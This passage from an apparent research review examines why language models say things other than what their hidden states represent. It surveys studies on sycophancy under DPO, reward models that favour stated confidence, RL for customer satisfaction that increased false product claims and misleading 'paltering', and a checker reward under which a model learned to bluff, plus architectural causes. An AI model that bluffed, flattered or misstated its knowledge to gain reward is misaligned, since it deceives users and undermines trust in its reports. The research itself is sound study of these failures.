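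Researchers found part of the mechanism that produces the tuned Gemma model's reports of injected concepts. Some features in the later layers promote the answer "No" and are most active when no concept is injected. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the "No" features and allow the model to answer "Yes". Restoring the "No" features to their normal level during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that post-training built a new connection between the internal state and the answer.

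Post-training also seems to prevent some accurate reports. Suppressing the tuned models' refusal behaviour increased their detection of injections, probably because these models have learned to deny having internal states. A further DPO experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained five tuned models on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart of internal states and the rejected answer denied it. At moderate injection strength, all five detected more injections, with few false alarms. Pairs that favoured an emotional tone mostly added false alarms, and pairs that favoured hedging had no effect. Training models to imitate the affirming answers without the rejected ones did not work either.

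### Whether an injected concept resembles a belief

Injected concepts have an advantage over facts for studying gaps between what a model represents and what it says. Experimenters know what is in the hidden state because they put it there, so the result doesn't depend on a probe, which might have learned the task itself rather than detected what the model represents.

But an injected concept disturbs the model's activations, so the model can answer correctly by detecting that something in them doesn't fit the prompt, without any access to what it represents as true. In the bus example from *Inside-Out*, the hidden states favour "Volvo Buses" and the output favours "BMW", but there is no such mismatch with the prompt to detect. A model that is good at detecting injections might be no better at expressing that kind of knowledge.

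When the researchers injected the concept "irony", Gemma denied detecting anything but then remarked that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke. The concept had affected the output even though the model did not report it. The researchers also found that detecting an injection and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. They describe the setting as highly artificial and leave open whether the mechanism matters for other kinds of self-report.

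A preference-tuning experiment on ordinary knowledge would need to measure both what a probe detects in the model and what the model answers. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim, comes closer to doing this.

### Training a model to contradict the user

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO to make two tuned models less sycophantic. Each of the 1,000 training pairs began with a prompt such as "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?" The user was wrong in half of the prompts and right in the other half, and the preferred answer corrected or agreed with them accordingly, so a model could not do well on both halves by always contradicting the user.

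To check whether the models still represented the error, Pandey trained a probe to distinguish prompts where the user was mistaken from prompts where the user was correct, and tested it on separate true and false statements. The sham arm used the same prompts with shuffled preferences, according to the appendix, although Pandey calls these pairs neutral in the main text. Pandey decided beforehand to count an AUROC change of less than 0.05 as no change.

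| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers before DPO | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophantic answers after DPO | 2% | 28% |
| Probe AUROC before | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe AUROC after DPO | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe AUROC after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

DPO changed the models' output a great deal but barely changed the probe results. If the probe detects the models' recognition of errors, DPO narrowed the gap by teaching them to act on that recognition. Mistral provides some direct evidence for this. Removing the direction for false statements from its hidden states reduced sycophancy by 14% before DPO and by 22% afterwards, so the behaviour seems to have become more closely tied to that direction. The reduction is odd, though, because one would expect a model without a signal for falsehood to have more trouble noticing the user's mistake.

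The probe result is less secure for Gemma, because its score started at only 0.674 and had little room to fall. The DPO test also used only 50 held-out questions. The probe was tested on statements that did not involve a user, so its stable score shows that the models still distinguish true from false statements in general. A direct measure of the gap would apply the probe to the prompts on which the model agreed with a mistaken user.

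Pandey found a similar pattern in two pairs of released models. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the attention heads most involved in it stayed largely the same. Removing the sycophancy direction from the newer model raised its rate by 27 points, to about 30%, which is still below the older model's normal rate. In the other pair, sycophancy was 3.6 times as high in Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B tuned with DPO on general preference data, as in Mistral 7B itself, and the heads involved again changed little. Neither comparison isolates preference tuning, because other things also changed between the models, but both are consistent with the formula, in which DPO can strengthen or weaken agreement depending on which answers are preferred in the training data.

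### Reward models that prefer confidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a step at which the reward can go wrong, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models by adding random confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, between 7 and 10 on one and between 0 and 3 on the other. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the raters had rejected the answer.

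They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B from supervised checkpoints with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for training a language model against a reward model. Ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but made stated confidence worse calibrated. To test whether the reward was responsible, they changed it in two ways.

In the arm called PPO-M, they trained the reward model further so that it preferred high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers that raters had rejected. In PPO-C, they kept the reward model and changed the calculation:

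r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the reward for the answer with the confidence score removed, m is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. For an answer whose reward is 1 above average, stating 90% adds 0.8 and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 below average, the signs reverse.

Both changes improved calibration over ordinary PPO, while accuracy stayed similar or improved. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Leng and colleagues also trained a model on the same prompts as PPO-M, including those that asked for a confidence score, but kept the original reward model. Its calibration was worse than PPO-M's. The prompts and the algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

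These experiments suggest that preference tuning can teach models to sound confident, but does not have to. They measure only outputs, so they cannot show whether the hidden states still represented uncertainty. Both methods also use the reward for an answer as a proxy for its correctness, so if raters like a wrong answer, the model will learn to be confident in it.

### Training for customer satisfaction

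Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a model acting as a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or doesn't settle the question. The researchers compared versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature, and its last column is calculated from those percentages.

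| Assistant's information | Claims before | Claims after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | +1.85 |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | +3.03 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | +2.76 |

Training made the assistant claim the feature far more often in every case. As with the raters in the hedging example, the customers could not check the claims before giving their ratings, so an assertion would please them whether or not it was true. The increase in log-odds, shown in the last column, was smaller where the claim was true. The gap in log-odds between products with and without the feature therefore fell from 3.96 to 3.05, so the claims kept most but not all of their connection with the information.

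Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model's beliefs had changed. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the statement and took the probability of the answer as its belief p. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|,

where y is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly), and 1 means that they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as uncommitted to reporting it.

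The large rise doesn't show that the claims lost their connection with the beliefs. In the hedging example, with equal numbers of familiar and doubtful questions, adding 2 to every log-odds raises the index from 0.48 to 0.73. This increase is almost as large as the reported one, and it comes entirely from a shift towards asserting. A correlation falls when nearly every claim is the same, even if the model is still less likely to assert an answer when it is less certain.

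The study measures the model's belief by its answer to a multiple-choice question, which differed from what it told a customer. Both answers are outputs, and the probabilities behind the multiple-choice answer don't show what a probe on the model's hidden states would find. The study also has no sham arm or imitation arm, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of further training on shopping conversations. However, general training effects are unlikely to explain most of the increase in false claims, because the increase is so large and the reward so clearly favours such claims.

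The training also increased true but misleading statements, such as praise for a fund's past returns that omits its risks. Liang and colleagues call this paltering and estimate that its harm to the customer nearly doubled after training. A gap study that only probes whether each statement is true would miss these answers.

### A reward that pays for bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a probe in experiments with reinforcement learning from a checker instead of raters. In their main task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model receives facts and rules and has to decide whether a certain conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model can prove this by listing everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. A valid list earns a reward r. The model can also claim, without a proof, that the conclusion follows. This claim always earns b, and it is a bluff if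 the conclusion doesn't follow.

The training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Let p be the share of honest attempts that pass the check, r the reward for passing, and b the reward for a bluff. An honest attempt receives pr on average, so the simplest prediction is that honesty survives training if pr/b is above 1. With p = 0.77, r = 1 and b = 0.81, the ratio is 0.95. Bluffing yields 0.04 more reward on average, so each update pushes the model slightly toward bluffing.

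The outcome also depends on whether the model can improve in time. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more as the model's work improved. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model learned to write valid lists more often. All four runs with the lottery ended in bluffing.

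A higher reward for honesty is not always better. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two models to find bugs in programs. When the ratio was 3, the models reported most of the real bugs, but they recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

For the logic task, a probe was trained on the starting model to tell whether a problem's conclusion followed, then applied unchanged to ten models whose training had ended in bluffing. It still separated problems where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the problems where the conclusion didn't follow. The hidden states had moved along the probe's direction towards the false answer, while the two kinds of problem remained separate. In the runs that ended in honest answers, the same probe and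 cutoff were 91% to 99.6% accurate.

This is good evidence that a reward can create a gap without any change in architecture. The starting model gave the honest answer about 99% of the time on these problems, so it began with almost no gap. The researchers made each unsolvable problem by changing one term in a solvable one, so both kinds had the same number of facts and rules, and a probe could not tell them apart by length.

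What the probe detects is less certain. In the starting model, the truth and the model's upcoming answer were nearly always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect the upcoming answer. The hidden states moved along with the bluffs, which suggests that it partly did. The remaining separation could then come from a slight preference for the honest answer that is too weak to change the output. Comparing the logits of the two answers would test this. If the logits separate the problems as well as the probe does, the gap lies at the decision threshold, as it did in the small Qwen model that always answered yes.

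### Teaching "I don't know" by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning may still be able to connect answers with knowledge, even though imitation failed to do so in the injection experiment, where the example answers had no relation to what the model knew. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that creates such a relation. The starting model answers each training question several times, and the share of correct answers estimates how well it knows the subject. Fine-tuning then weights each example by this score. When the score is low, the model also learns to produce a special token meaning "I don't know".

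*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested several kinds of fine-tuning on questions about things that don't exist. With one method, Recall Rewrite, the model refused a much larger share of these unanswerable questions. It also refused ordinary factual questions most often of the models tested, so part of the gain may come from refusing more in general. In the terms of the DPO example, a constant shift towards "I don't know" would catch more unanswerable questions without making refusals depend more on what the model knows.

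### What makes the results differ

| Study | What the training favoured | Change in the output | Evidence about the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | General preferred answers | Fewer false reports | Experimenters set the state |
| Pandey | Correcting a mistaken user | Less sycophancy | Probe nearly unchanged |
| Leng and colleagues | High confidence, then confidence that matches quality | Calibration worsened, then improved | None |
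| Liang and colleagues | Immediate satisfaction | More false claims | Answers to a second question |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Bluffing, when it paid more | More bluffing | Probe still separated the cases |

Liang and colleagues' results and the ordinary PPO arm of Leng and colleagues' study support the claim that preference tuning causes the gap, although neither study measured hidden states. Bottman and Oblomkov did measure them, but for a programmed reward. The injection experiments and Pandey's DPO runs are evidence against the claim as a general rule, because in both, preference tuning brought the output closer to the internal state.

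The clearest difference is what the reward depended on. Pandey's pairs favoured agreeing with the user when the user was right and correcting the user when the user was wrong, so a model could earn the reward by using its knowledge. The shopping customers rewarded a promise whether it was true or false. This difference doesn't explain the injection experiments, where DPO still helped even though the pairs contained no information about the injected concepts.

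The effect also depends on how honest the model is before tuning. The OLMo SFT checkpoint gave many false reports, so it had a lot of room to improve. The model in the logic task was already almost perfectly honest, so it could get much worse but not much better. Training both on the same data could therefore change their gaps in opposite directions.

None of the five experiments combines ordinary preference data with a sham arm, an imitation arm and a probe for the same fact the model has to state. An experiment with all four could also vary whether raters can check the answers. If the gap widens only when they can't, changing how raters judge answers would be a better first step than replacing DPO with another algorithm.

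## Testing whether architecture causes the gap

The preference-tuning experiments changed the training but kept the network the same. To test architecture, researchers need to change the network and keep the training the same. They also need a more specific claim than "the architecture causes the gap", because the failure could occur in different parts of the network. The output layer might be unable to pass on what the last hidden state holds. The answer might form so late that too few layers remain to use it. Or the model's memory of the earlier text might fail to store or retrieve the information. Each possibility needs its own test.

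### What the output layer passes on

The output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Most models normalise the hidden state just before this step, which removes differences in its overall length. A hidden state usually has a few thousand numbers and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so there are many more logits than numbers in the state. Let r be the normalised state and ℓ = Wr the complete list of logits. If W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, the logits determine the state exactly:

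r = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀℓ.

Suppose the state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state (2, −1) gives the logits 2, −1 and 1, so the model outputs the first token. Someone who sees only that token learns little about the state's second number, but the second logit equals that number.

A linear probe on the complete logits can also produce exactly the same scores as a linear probe on r, because the probe on r computes a weighted sum of r's numbers, and each of those numbers is a weighted sum of the logits. If a probe on the normalised final state finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the logits still contain the right answer, but the output layer has given another token a higher logit.

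Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, discards only a constant added to every logit, so the probabilities also determine the normalised state unless some change in the state would raise every logit equally. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this link between states and outputs to study models whose weights are secret. All of a model's outputs lie in a space with no more dimensions than its hidden state has numbers. They collected outputs until new ones stopped adding dimensions, and estimated that the hidden states of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 numbers.

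The argument has practical limits. A property might change the logits so little that rounding erases it. A probe on the state before normalisation can also use the state vector's length, which the logits don't contain. Most users see only the chosen word, not the logits.

### Comparing two decoders

The argument also doesn't cover cases where only a few logits are recorded. In the name-matching task, Ravulapalli and Chadha recorded the logits of 25 candidate words, and 25 logits can't determine a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Their inequality therefore allows information to be lost at this step. The loss is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R), the information about the right answer Z that is in the final state R but not in the candidate logits S.

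Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for such a loss in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final state and another on the candidate logits of the same prompts. They tested both on a prompt template that was not used to train either decoder and compared their log loss, which is higher when a decoder gives the right word a lower probability. At the last checkpoint, the model got 193 of the 250 test prompts wrong. On those errors, the logit decoder's log loss minus the state decoder's was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.179 to 0.162), so the state decoder had no detectable advantage. On all 250 prompts the difference was 0.096, and that interval also included zero.

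This is weak evidence that the output layer loses nothing, because neither decoder worked well. On the 193 errors, the state decoder found the right word 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. A decoder that only identified the six words in the prompt and picked one at random would be right 16.7% of the time.

At an early checkpoint, the logit decoder's loss was 1.811 lower than the state decoder's, which is a clearer sign that the comparison is flawed. The network computes the logits from the final state, so an ideal decoder would do at least as well with the state as with the logits, and the difference must come from how the decoders were fitted. The state decoder had 2,048 inputs but only 500 training examples, 20 for each of the 25 words, so it could easily have overfitted. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that decoder capacity, the small training set and the change of template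 all limit the comparison. A stronger test would start with a state decoder that succeeds where the model answers wrongly, then check whether a logit decoder can match it.

A probe did work on another of their tasks, in which six models had to track a variable's value through a Python program. When a model gave the wrong value, the probe often recovered the right one, at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate expected from guessing among the values in the prompt. But it never did better than the model's own logits, which ranked the right value second in 29% to 41% of cases. The probe therefore gave no evidence of information missing from the logits.

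In the name-matching task, the probe was most accurate before the last layer. At the end of Pythia-1.4B's pretraining, a probe at the last layer was about 38% accurate, 32 points below the best layer. The output layer can't explain this drop, because the drop occurs before it. The drop also doesn't show that the information was lost, since it may still be present at the last layer in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

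### What the softmax bottleneck restricts

The output layer does have a known limitation, which Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) described in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Imagine a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. Each cell holds the logarithm of the correct probability of that token in that context. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. A model whose hidden states have d numbers can only produce a table of logits with rank d or less. Adding a constant to a row doesn't affect the probabilities, and such shifts change the rank by at most 1. So if

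d < rank − 1,

the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens, with weights pointing east (1, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −1). The state (3, 0) gives the logits 3, 0, −3 and 0, and the east token gets a probability of 91%. Pointing the state in another direction makes another token the most likely one. But the logits for east and west always add up to zero, and so do those for north and south. This means that

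P(east) × P(west) = P(north) × P(south).

The model therefore can't give east and west 45% each and north and south 5% each, because the products would be 0.2025 and 0.0025.

The softmax bottleneck restricts which combinations of probabilities a model can produce across contexts, but the model can still choose the right token. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that hidden states with only two numbers are enough to give the most likely next token the right probability, to any precision and for a vocabulary of any size, so the bottleneck alone can't explain why Gemma ranked "BMW" above "Volvo".

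The limit on rank can still make predictions worse. Yang and colleagues removed it by replacing the single softmax with a weighted average of several. On Penn Treebank, a standard test of next-word prediction, this lowered perplexity from 51.1 for the best earlier model to 47.69, with slightly fewer parameters. (Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual next words higher probabilities.) The study did not use probes, so it does not show whether the change also narrowed the gap between what the model represents and what it says.

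### How the output layer affects training

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. The error in each logit produces a correction signal, called the gradient, that passes back through the output layer to the rest of the network. There is one error for every token in the vocabulary, but the signal that reaches the last hidden state has only as many numbers as that state. Godey and Artzi found that 95% to 99% of the gradient's size disappeared at this step in five model families.

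Part of that figure follows from the shape of the layer. The missing part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in the hidden state could produce with W fixed. So the percentage doesn't directly measure how much useful feedback the network loses.

Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol, such as "A A A A". A transformer can represent this rule for any vocabulary size. They trained models with 106 million parameters on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The models had more trouble learning as the vocabulary grew, and for the largest vocabularies no learning rate they tried worked properly, even though each symbol would have appeared about 300 times.

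They also trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on the same 11 billion tokens of text. All eight had the same transformer layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but each had an output layer of a different rank, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training, to reach the rank-32 model's final loss. The rank-2,048 and rank-4,096 models differed much less, by 0.55 points in average benchmark score.

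Researchers could also use these models to test the output layer's effect on the gap. A rank-32 output layer ignores 4,064 of the 4,096 independent directions in the final hidden state, so information along those directions can't affect the logits. Godey and Artzi measured only outputs, but a researcher could train probes on the final states of all eight models. If the answers improve with rank while probe accuracy stays the same, the output layer is limiting what the model can express. If the probes improve too, the better feedback has also improved the hidden states.

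Such a result would count as an effect of architecture but would arise partly through training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes adding another route for predictions and gradients to reduce the limit on expression and the loss of feedback.

### Answers that arrive too late

A property can be present in the last hidden state but be computed too late for the layers that would have used it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this with questions that require two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They studied six LLaMA and Pythia models, focusing on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

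Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to find out when each name appeared. They copied a hidden state into another prompt, at a position where the model would normally describe a person or thing, and checked which one it described. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the linking name (John Lennon in the example) first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The final answer first appeared at layers 13.5 and 17.2, respectively. They suggest that the layers remaining after the linking name appears may not contain the fact the model needs next.

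The delay varies between models. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the linking name appeared slightly earlier on wrong answers than on right ones.

Patchscopes could recover the final answer from the last token in 33% to 65% of the wrong cases, depending on the model. Some of these errors therefore seem to involve a gap between what the model represents and what it says. But Patchscopes runs the copied state through more layers, so the model may sometimes have worked out the answer during the test instead of already representing it.

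Biran and colleagues then used back-patching to give the models extra computation. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the remaining layers again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the token. However, they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. Some corrections could be luck, and repeating the procedure with hidden states from unrelated questions would show how many.

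Back-patching doesn't change the weights, so when it works, the model must already have stored the necessary fact somewhere. This supports the claim that it ran out of layers. But training determines which layers store which facts. If training had also stored the spouses of musicians in later layers, the same network might have answered correctly. Looped transformers avoid this problem because every stored fact is available each time the layers run again.

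### Tuning can delay a prediction

Training can also change when an answer arrives while the number of layers stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. He decoded a next-token distribution from every layer and measured its distance from the model's final distribution,

D(p_layer ‖ p_final),

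where D is the same measure as in the pretraining loss. A large value in a late layer means that the model has not yet settled on its prediction. This "convergence gap" is a distance between layers of one model, so it is different from the representation-output gap.

In all six pairs, the tuned model's predictions settled in later layers. This could be because tuned models' final predictions are more confident, so Zhou also compared only predictions with similar final probabilities. The tuned models' late layers were still further from the final distribution, by 0.425 or 0.762 depending on how he decoded the layers.

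Prompt format explains part of the difference. When Zhou had both versions process the same text, the tuned models' late layers were further from their final predictions than the untuned models' were, by 1.181 with the chat template and 0.549 without it.

Zhou then replaced the feed-forward blocks in about 40% of a model's layers with the matching blocks from its base or tuned version. Every layer has one of these blocks, which processes each position separately. The table shows the average change in the distance over the last fifth of the layers, for five of the six pairs.

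| Replacement | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned blocks placed in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base blocks placed in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Putting the tuned model's late blocks into the base model delayed its predictions, and putting the base model's late blocks into the tuned model made its predictions settle earlier. A random change of matching size had almost no effect (+0.003). The evidence is stronger for the tuned models. In a further check with different groups of layers, one estimate of the delay in base models fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero.

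If the number of layers alone determined when an answer arrives, the base and tuned versions would settle on it at the same point. A late answer in a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that architecture causes the delay, unless the answer also arrives late in the base model. The result is consistent with Lu and colleagues' work, which found signs that answers arrive later in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B.

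Settling later may not cause errors, though. Zhou measured when the next-token prediction stops changing, not when the model represents a fact. In Gemma 3 4B, putting the base model's late blocks into the tuned model made its replies to ordinary assistant prompts much worse. A judge preferred the unmodified model's reply for 94.7% of them. But accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 85.0% to 92.5%. The delay in this model seems more related to producing an assistant's style than to finding the answer.

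### Storage and retrieval in Mamba

At each token t, every layer of Mamba updates its fixed-size state by

h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t,

where x_t represents the current token, A is negative, and B_t controls how the token enters the state. The gate Δ_t sets how much the state changes. Take a state with a single number and let A = −1 and B_t = 1. With Δ_t = 3, the layer keeps 5% of the old state and adds three times the new input. With Δ_t = 0.01, it keeps 99% and adds 1% of the input. Even that small gate is too large for long texts, because after 1,000 more tokens less than 0.005% of the original value remains. A model has to open the gate for relevant tokens and nearly close it for all the others.

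Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested whether the size of Mamba's state explains why it is worse than transformers at finding information in a text. They named a person, gave the model a phone book and then asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model had to store only one ten-digit number. The larger of the two models has about a million values in each layer's state, so capacity should not have been a problem.

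Mamba still did poorly with long phone books. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on them. The word contains no part of the phone number, so the model must have had trouble recognising the right entry when reading it.

To separate storage from retrieval, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained probes to read the right profession from the state after the entry had passed. The probes did worse without the word "target", and the profession became readable only in later layers. In this test, what the model stored got worse along with what it said. If the model had only failed to retrieve the information, the probes would have done equally well with and without the word.

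Changing the gates showed that they caused the difference in accuracy. The researchers recorded the gate values for the ten digits in a run with the word "target" and copied them into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked phone book. Copying the values from the run without the word into the run with it lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked phone book. Enlarging the gates at the right digits brought accuracy close to 100%.

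The gates opened too little because the model identified the right entry too late. With the extra word, a probe could tell relevant digits from irrelevant ones within one or two layers. Without it, the probe needed nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to reflect the difference. By then, the text had already passed through layers that needed to store the number, so the failure came largely from late identification rather than a limit on memory.

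Yarden and colleagues leave open whether architecture or training causes the failure. Mamba computes each gate from the current token's representation alone, so information about a distant question can affect the gate only after reaching that representation. But training on ordinary text may also put little pressure on a model to learn to move that information quickly. Their experiment compares prompts within trained models, so it can locate a failure but not explain why the model developed it.

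### Different architectures trained on the same data

*From Architecture to Output* compared architectures with matched training but measured only the models' answers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) measured both hidden states and output in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size. Both models were trained on SlimPajama, a public text dataset.

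The researchers deliberately created a gap by fine-tuning copies of each model on eleven tasks, such as addition and judging a text's sentiment. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". The table gives the average scores over the eleven tasks. The output averages are calculated from the separate task scores.

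| Measure | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe, "Bob" prompts | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference-of-means probe, "Bob" prompts | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Model's output, "Alice" prompts | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model's output, "Bob" prompts | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The same fine-tuning had nearly the same effect on the output of both architectures, and probes could still find the correct answers in both. The probes did slightly better on Mamba. (The paper's summary also gives scores of 0.76 and 0.52 for a probe trained on pairs of contrasting answers. The second figure looks like an error, because the transformer's separate task scores average 0.71.)

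This is good evidence that training can create a gap in models with and without attention. It is weaker evidence about gaps that nobody intended, because the training explicitly rewarded wrong answers. The study also used only one pretrained model of each type, and models that share a dataset can still differ in other parts of their training. Those differences, rather than architecture, could explain a small difference between the probes.

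### Crossing architecture with the objective

A more complete experiment would train two architectures under two objectives and measure the gap in all four combinations. The objectives could come from the sham and preference arms of the preference-tuning experiments, with raters who can't check the answers. Every model would get the same pretraining text and preference prompts.

The effect of architecture is the average difference between architectures B and A over the two objectives. The effect of the objective is the average difference between preference and sham training over the two architectures. The interaction is the extent to which the objective's effect depends on the architecture:

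interaction = (G_B,preference − G_B,sham) − (G_A,preference − G_A,sham).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Possible result | A, sham | A, preference | B, sham | B, preference | Effect of architecture | Effect of objective | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only architecture matters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the objective matters | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
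| Both matter separately | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mostly the combination matters | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the gap is large only when architecture B gets preference training. B's gap is no larger than A's after sham training, and preference training hardly changes A's. Changing either the architecture or the objective would therefore prevent most of the gap, although the averages suggest that each has only a moderate effect. This result could occur if preference training makes an answer settle several layers later. A deep network might still have enough layers left to use the answer, while a shallow one might not.

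A test should compare two architectures that differ only in the feature the claim is about. Replacing a transformer with Mamba changes many things at once, so a difference in the gap would not show which change caused it.

| Claim | What to change | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The output layer can't pass the answer on | The rank of the output layer | A probe on the final state stays accurate, and the answers improve with rank |
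| The answer arrives too late | The number of layers or loops | Extra layers help most on questions where the answer appears late |
| The memory fails to store the answer | The size of the state, or what controls the gates | A probe on the state improves, and the answers improve with it |
| The memory fails to retrieve the answer | How the model reads from its state | A probe on the state stays the same, and the answers improve |

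Each combination needs several training runs, because two runs of the same recipe can end with different gaps. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the interaction has a standard error of 0.06 with one run per combination, twice that of either main effect. An interaction of 0.18 would be three standard errors from zero, but detecting one of 0.05 at two standard errors would take about six runs per combination, or 24 models. Training that many large models is expensive, so researchers will probably have to use small ones, and the result may not hold for large ones.

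The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Suppose preference training lowers the accuracy of A's answers from 0.95 to 0.90 and the accuracy of B's from 0.70 to 0.525, while the probes stay the same. B's gap grows by 0.175 and A's by only 0.05, which looks like a strong interaction. But the log-odds of a correct answer fall by about 0.75 in both, so B's accuracy may have fallen further only because it started closer to 50%. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

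## Attributing an honesty failure to a training method

Most people who have to explain an honesty failure can't train two dozen models to find its cause. They have the released model that said something false, perhaps also its base version, and occasionally a few intermediate checkpoints. They can still ask five questions in order and claim only what the answers support.

| Question | If yes | If no |
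|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent the truth? | The output fails to express something the model has | The model may be ignorant, in which case there is no gap to explain |
| Does it still fail under a fair prompt? | The failure isn't just an effect of one prompt | The original test caused or exaggerated the failure |
| Does the base model fail in the same way? | Post-training isn't the only cause | Some part of post-training probably contributed |
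| Does the failure change mainly at one stage? | Something about that stage changed it, such as its data, its objective or its place in the sequence | Several stages contributed, or the cause lies elsewhere |
| Does repeating that stage alone reproduce the failure, and does reversing it remove it? | That stage, with that data, can cause the failure in that model | The stage's effect depends on something else |

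A fair prompt states the task clearly and allows the honest answer without hinting at it. Reversing a stage means training the same starting checkpoint with the opposite preference, or on data without the suspected feature. Only the answer to the last question can justify attributing the failure to a training method, and then only to that method used with that data.

### Telling ignorance from non-expression

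*Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer a hallucination if the model lacks the fact, and deception if the model has the fact but doesn't express it. "Deception" here doesn't imply intention.

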